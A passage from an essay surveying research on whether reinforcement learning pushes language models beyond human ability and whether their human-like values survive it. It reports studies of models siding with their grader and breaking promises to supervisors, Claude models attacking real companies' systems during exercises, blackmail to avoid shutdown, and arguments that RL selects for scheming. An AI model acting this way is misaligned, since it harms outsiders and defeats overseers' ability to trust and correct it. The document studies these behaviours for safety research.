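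In these experiments, unlike RL, distillation did widen the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. This result gives less support to the idea of a human-level ceiling than it may seem to, because the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with large-scale RL, and an imitator can learn whatever its teacher found by trial and error. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and thought that more RL, or RL in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many turns, might do better.

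One early reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning was correct as well as its answer. A more important objection came from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. During training, a model typically gets about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, its chance per attempt is probably somewhere near 1 in 8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already

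$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model no longer solves some other problems in 256 attempts. The overall score can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

Chen and colleagues found this in a model with 7 billion parameters. During ordinary RLVR, it began solving some problems it had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% (three more questions) on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question American competition exam, but hardly changed it on two other difficult benchmarks. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem,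 since a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt would fail all 256 about three times in four.

Other experiments tested whether RL can combine simple skills into complex ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, and that the base model lacked the resulting lines of reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if earlier training had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL made no progress, even though the model could already solve the problems one at a time. RL seems able to extend a model's abilities step by step, provided that the model sometimes succeeds at the first step.

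Another way to test what RL adds is to try to get the same gain without it. If RL only makes a model's already likely answers more likely, a lower temperature might do as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied the $p^{1/T}$ rule to whole answers instead of single tokens, since a likely first token can lead only to unlikely answers. They reported that base models sampled this way, with no additional training, nearly matched RL on several benchmarks and sometimes beat it.

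This did not hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the method on a base model with 4 billion parameters and found no consistent benefit on AIME problems, where RL raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

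RL changed only a few decisions, but the base model would not have made those choices by itself, and each one affected everything that followed. With tokens borrowed from the RL model, the base model's answers became nearly twice as long. On this evidence, Byrnes was right that pretraining supplies most of what a model uses, at least for small models on exam questions. But this doesn't show that RL leaves a model near the level of the people who wrote its data.

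### The record of 2026

The largest models of 2026 have solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

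A more famous result overshadowed theirs the same day, when Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and Williams explains that he published no ordinary paper. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

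Claude had human help with the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even so, Claude had no existing proof to copy, and mathematicians had been looking for one for more than 160 years.

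These results rule out a human-level ceiling on AI as developers now build it, at least in mathematics. They don't show what prediction alone can do, because all of these models were also trained with RL, and the Riemann proof also relied on a human guide and a program that could check each step. The results are therefore consistent with the view that prediction pushes only weakly past human level. To settle that question, researchers would have to give a large base model the same problems, checker and number of attempts.

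### Learning after training

Byrnes argued in 2026 that imitation has a different limit involving continual learning, the way people keep gaining knowledge and skill over months and years. Studying a new subject for a year changes a person's brain, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends. To imitate the student, the model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of small brain changes while only the text it reads and writes changes. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where such a learning process leads is to run it, in which case the new ability comes from the learning process rather than from imitation.

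Byrnes imagined training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it several linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas build on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. The model has a fixed number of layers to make sense of them before it writes its next token, and it starts again from the first layer for each new token.

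One commenter replied that the model could write notes. Its first layers can then read what its last layers worked out, so the number of layers does not limit the length of a chain of reasoning. Byrnes answered that the notes would make no more sense to the model than the original textbook did. The commenter thought RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and to try another when one failed. He agreed that current models were bad at this, and neither he nor Byrnes had run the experiment.

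Byrnes extended the claim to models trained with RL. He imagined a data centre full of language models, sealed in a box with no human help for the equivalent of a hundred years. People in that position would invent new fields of science, but he thinks the models would not, however much they could write down, because they can use new concepts fluently only if those concepts are in their weights.

Models could update their weights by training on what they have worked out. Byrnes accepts that this would be real continual learning, but doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. When a commenter pointed to a recent system that seemed to make progress much as human mathematicians do, Byrnes objected that it used the proof checker Lean to tell good proofs from bad ones, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

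This objection still applies to the later Riemann proof, which also relied on Lean and a mathematician's guidance. But the proof makes the more general pessimism harder to maintain. Byrnes had said that models fail when they face many interlocking ideas that are not in their training data, and a new proof of 17 million lines probably contains many of those.

AI might not need to invent whole fields to speed up its own development. The commenter who defended note-taking argued that many easy improvements in AI research can still be made with existing concepts. Models have already learned the relevant statistics, machine learning and engineering in training, so on this view they would need to learn much less while working than scientists sealed in a box would.

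## Do human-like values survive reinforcement learning? The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Byrnes's doubts about continual learning are half of a dilemma he set out in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). He argues that an AI that can run a company for years or found a new science must have some way of finding the right actions, because random ones would almost never work. The only two ways he knows of that work in practice are imitating skilled people and consequentialism, which means searching for actions that bring about a desired outcome.

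Byrnes considers imitation fairly safe, because the people it copies are mostly not ruthless, but he thinks it can't take a model far beyond what people already know. So he thinks either language models will keep getting their ability from imitation and another kind of AI will become superintelligent, or developers will take language models much further, which would require making them consequentialists. He expects the first, but says it hardly matters which happens, because the superintelligence would be a consequentialist either way and consequentialists are ruthless by default.

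He argues that they are ruthless because a search for the best way to reach a goal also finds ways that the programmers didn't intend. An AI that counts human happiness as good will look for the surest way to make people happy, which might be to drug them by force. An AI given a rule against lying will learn to avoid getting caught rather than to stop lying.

People are an exception, because they built science and industry by pursuing goals and yet are relatively mild. Byrnes attributes this mildness to social instincts that evolution gave them, and he says nobody knows how to write such instincts into an AI's reward. The dilemma therefore depends on whether a language model learns some substitute for these instincts from human text, and whether that substitute survives when RL trains the model to pursue goals.

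### How RL could select for ruthlessness

Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that RL would erode a base model's niceness. He divided the model's behaviour into lasting niceness, conditional niceness that ends when the model could gain from betrayal, and behaviour that isn't nice at all, such as grumpiness or incoherence. He thought lasting niceness was much more common than conditional niceness, since kindness in internet text is rarely part of a plan to betray someone. RL from feedback removes most of the bad behaviour, but raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart until an opportunity for betrayal comes, so the ratio between them stays the same. RLVR then rewards success by any means that the checking program accepts, and Byrnes expected this to favour conditional niceness.

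A small advantage would be enough. Suppose lasting niceness starts out 30 times as common, and each round of RLVR strengthens conditional niceness by 1% more. After $n$ rounds the ratio is

$$\frac{30}{1.01^n}$$

which falls to 1 after about 340 rounds. If conditional niceness has no advantage, the ratio stays at 30 however long training lasts. Much therefore depends on how often cheating pays in training. Byrnes accepted that developers would fix tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he didn't know whether they could remove the advantage entirely. An AI could do almost any job better if it first secretly copied itself and gathered resources, provided that it got away with it. His evidence that RLVR was already having this effect was thin, mainly reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

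He did not think that earlier models were secretly scheming. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic went further in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He wrote that he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, would want on reflection over what a median human would want. Hubinger was still very worried about later models.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post suggested that RL on a model built from human imitation might produce a consequentialist with human-like goals. Another thought it more likely than not that good character instilled by training would last. He imagined something like a very good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals but is principled enough to avoid anything very dangerous.

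Byrnes replied that the influence of pretraining would be diluted. If sealed-off models kept training on their own ideas, he argued, they would need an objective measure of success to select which ideas to keep, or errors would compound. Eventually nearly everything in the model would come from that objective rather than from human text.

The more hopeful commenter answered that developers could include character training at every stage, so that it always made up some share of the training. The commenter also suggested that the model could judge new lessons by its existing values, as people do. This second safeguard works only while those values are still good, because a model whose values had drifted would use the drifted ones to judge.

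### Staying close to the imitator

Developers have a more direct way to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. During RL they can add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model, usually the one RL started from. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\text{reward}(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

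where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $y$ is an output and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the reference model does something with probability $p$, a model that always does it, but otherwise acts like the reference, has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. That comes to 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for something the reference does once in 100 times, and 10 nats for once in 22,000. For something the reference never does, it is infinite. If the reference were a trusted person, the penalty would therefore rule out anything that person would never do.

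In practice, the reference is a model that predicts people. Cohen and Hutter think pure imitators are probably safe, but they are much less confident about an RL system that merely stays close to one. They and two co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, explain the problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), first posted a year before Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitators. They point out that a careful predictor can't rule out everything a person would never do, especially in new situations, and RL can exploit whatever probability the predictor still gives to those actions.

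They prove this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable theory of how the person behaves and gives more weight to theories with shorter programs. Take any theory that fits the person's past behaviour. On a rival theory, the person behaves in exactly the same way until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the rival's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight is at least

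$$w(\text{rival}) \geq 2^{-\Delta}\, w(\text{original})$$

The theories make the same predictions until the event, so no data from before it can change their relative weight. The predictor must therefore give the switch a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ or more. This means an RL system can switch to seeking reward for a one-off penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it then seeks reward. The penalty is small if the event is simple to describe, because "get the most reward" is a very short goal. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

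Real language models are not ideal predictors, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open model. One copy played a student and another a teacher, and RL rewarded the teacher according to how positively a sentiment-rating program scored the student's replies. The researchers had trouble tuning the usual penalty, so they gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but after that even the reference model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little more.

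When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. A model can therefore diverge only slightly from the predictor and still behave very differently from people. The experiment included only six successful training runs, and the behaviour it produced was rude rather than dangerous. It supports the claim that RL can switch an imitator to simple, inhuman behaviour with little divergence from the predictor, but it doesn't show a model switching to a plan for gaining control.

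Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference model. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\pi_0(a) = \min_{\nu \in \text{plausible set}} \nu(a)$$

If three theories give an action probabilities of 10%, 4% and zero, the reference gives it zero. The probabilities of all the actions add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. As long as the true theory is in the set, staying close to this reference keeps the system at least as close to the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such a reference for a large model, and acknowledged that using one could limit how far the system surpassed people.

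### Honesty that depends on the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, and OpenAI measured something close to Byrnes's conditional niceness. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in an RL run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. They tested whether each version did what users and developers wanted or what its grader, the process that scores answers, would reward.

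These usually coincide, so the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks that separated them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some style of code, $f$, and OpenAI's leaders or users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The result was the difference in how often the two copies used the style:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

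The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader and −100 for one that always sides with the other party. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than early ones did. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, so RL had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

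The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues report how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

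The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. It could keep its word, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

The researchers checked the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after another lab trained it to cheat on tests for reward. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

This is the best evidence so far for Byrnes's selection argument, since good behaviour became more dependent on reward as RL went on. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so they can't show whether character training would have held up under RL. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some longer-term goal, and Byrnes's scheming AI would have to be the second kind.

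### Reckless, but still on task

Safety-trained models have also done harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judges the motives of Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during four security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access.

Anthropic attributes their behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Clearer evidence made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the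 attack. It went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide anything from overseers. So these models were not the schemers Byrnes fears, although they did treat harm to outsiders as an acceptable way of finishing a task. However, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is less reassuring about the models' openness.

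It is unclear whether RL caused any of this. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of RL training, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more alignment tasks to RL reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become steadily more ruthless as developers use more RL. However, Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and it was judging its own models. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate the incidents.

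### How far taught values spread

An earlier fault in Claude seems to have come from imitation. In tests with fictional ethical dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that RL was not the main cause. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. When a model had tools and a goal of its own, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining and continued what looked like a dramatic story about an AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Human text includes a lot of fiction about treacherous machines, and a model that imitates human text well learns from that fiction as well as from examples of human kindness.

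Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
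| A larger set with such reasoning | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data worked best, even though the person faced the dilemma in training and the AI faced it in the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%.

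These results weaken Byrnes's dilution argument, because three million tokens are a tiny share of the text a model learns from. If so little text can change behaviour this much, the share of training that comes from human text is a poor guide to how much influence that text keeps. By the same reasoning, a small amount of bad training might make a model much less safe.

In another experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of such documents persisted through RL, but they tested this only with RL tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, which is the subject of Byrnes's argument.

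OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar approach. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, training on documents about good AIs or bad ones made little difference. OpenAI describes these results as early, and they suggest that later training can erase bad lessons as well as good ones.

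In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem when they trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, which improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their advice data shows that taught values can spread much further, though this may not be typical.

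### Characters from pretraining

Lindsey also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which presents the theory that gives the most hope for human-like values. According to the theory, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users are then dealing with something like a character in a story. The theory resembles Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress, but it treats the character's psychology as a good guide to what the system will do. Anthropic even says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

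The theory explains some strange results. For example, training a model on archaic bird names can make it answer unrelated questions in Victorian prose, as though it had selected a character from the period. Training a model to be bad in one way can make it bad in others, because characters who do one bad thing tend to do more. The theory also fits the finding that Claude behaves worse under another name. If the theory is right, adjusting a human-like character may be easier for RL than building an alien mind from scratch. That would support the commenters who expect human-like goals to survive.

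*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligence. No superintelligence wrote any of the training text, so training has no such character to select and must extrapolate from human ones. It does this through RLVR, which is very different from the way people grow and revise their values. The post compares RLVR to making someone solve mathematics and programming problems while giving them heroin and electric shocks.

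The post also describes how a character can affect a reasoning model, which typically suggests several answers and picks the best. Suppose a robot is making coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character would not suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. But RL strengthens whatever ways of suggesting and choosing answers succeed at the task, and a model doesn't need a character to try an answer, say "wait" and try another.

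One commenter replied that a model would never suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, because the motives that training had already strengthened would mostly persist as it became more capable. He worried more about a character that had only pretended to be good and would stop pretending once it was powerful, which is much like Byrnes's conditional niceness. Another commenter pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either.

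A third suggested that developers could avoid the extrapolation by building well-behaved AIs of about human ability to do safety research, and leaving the problem of superintelligence to them.
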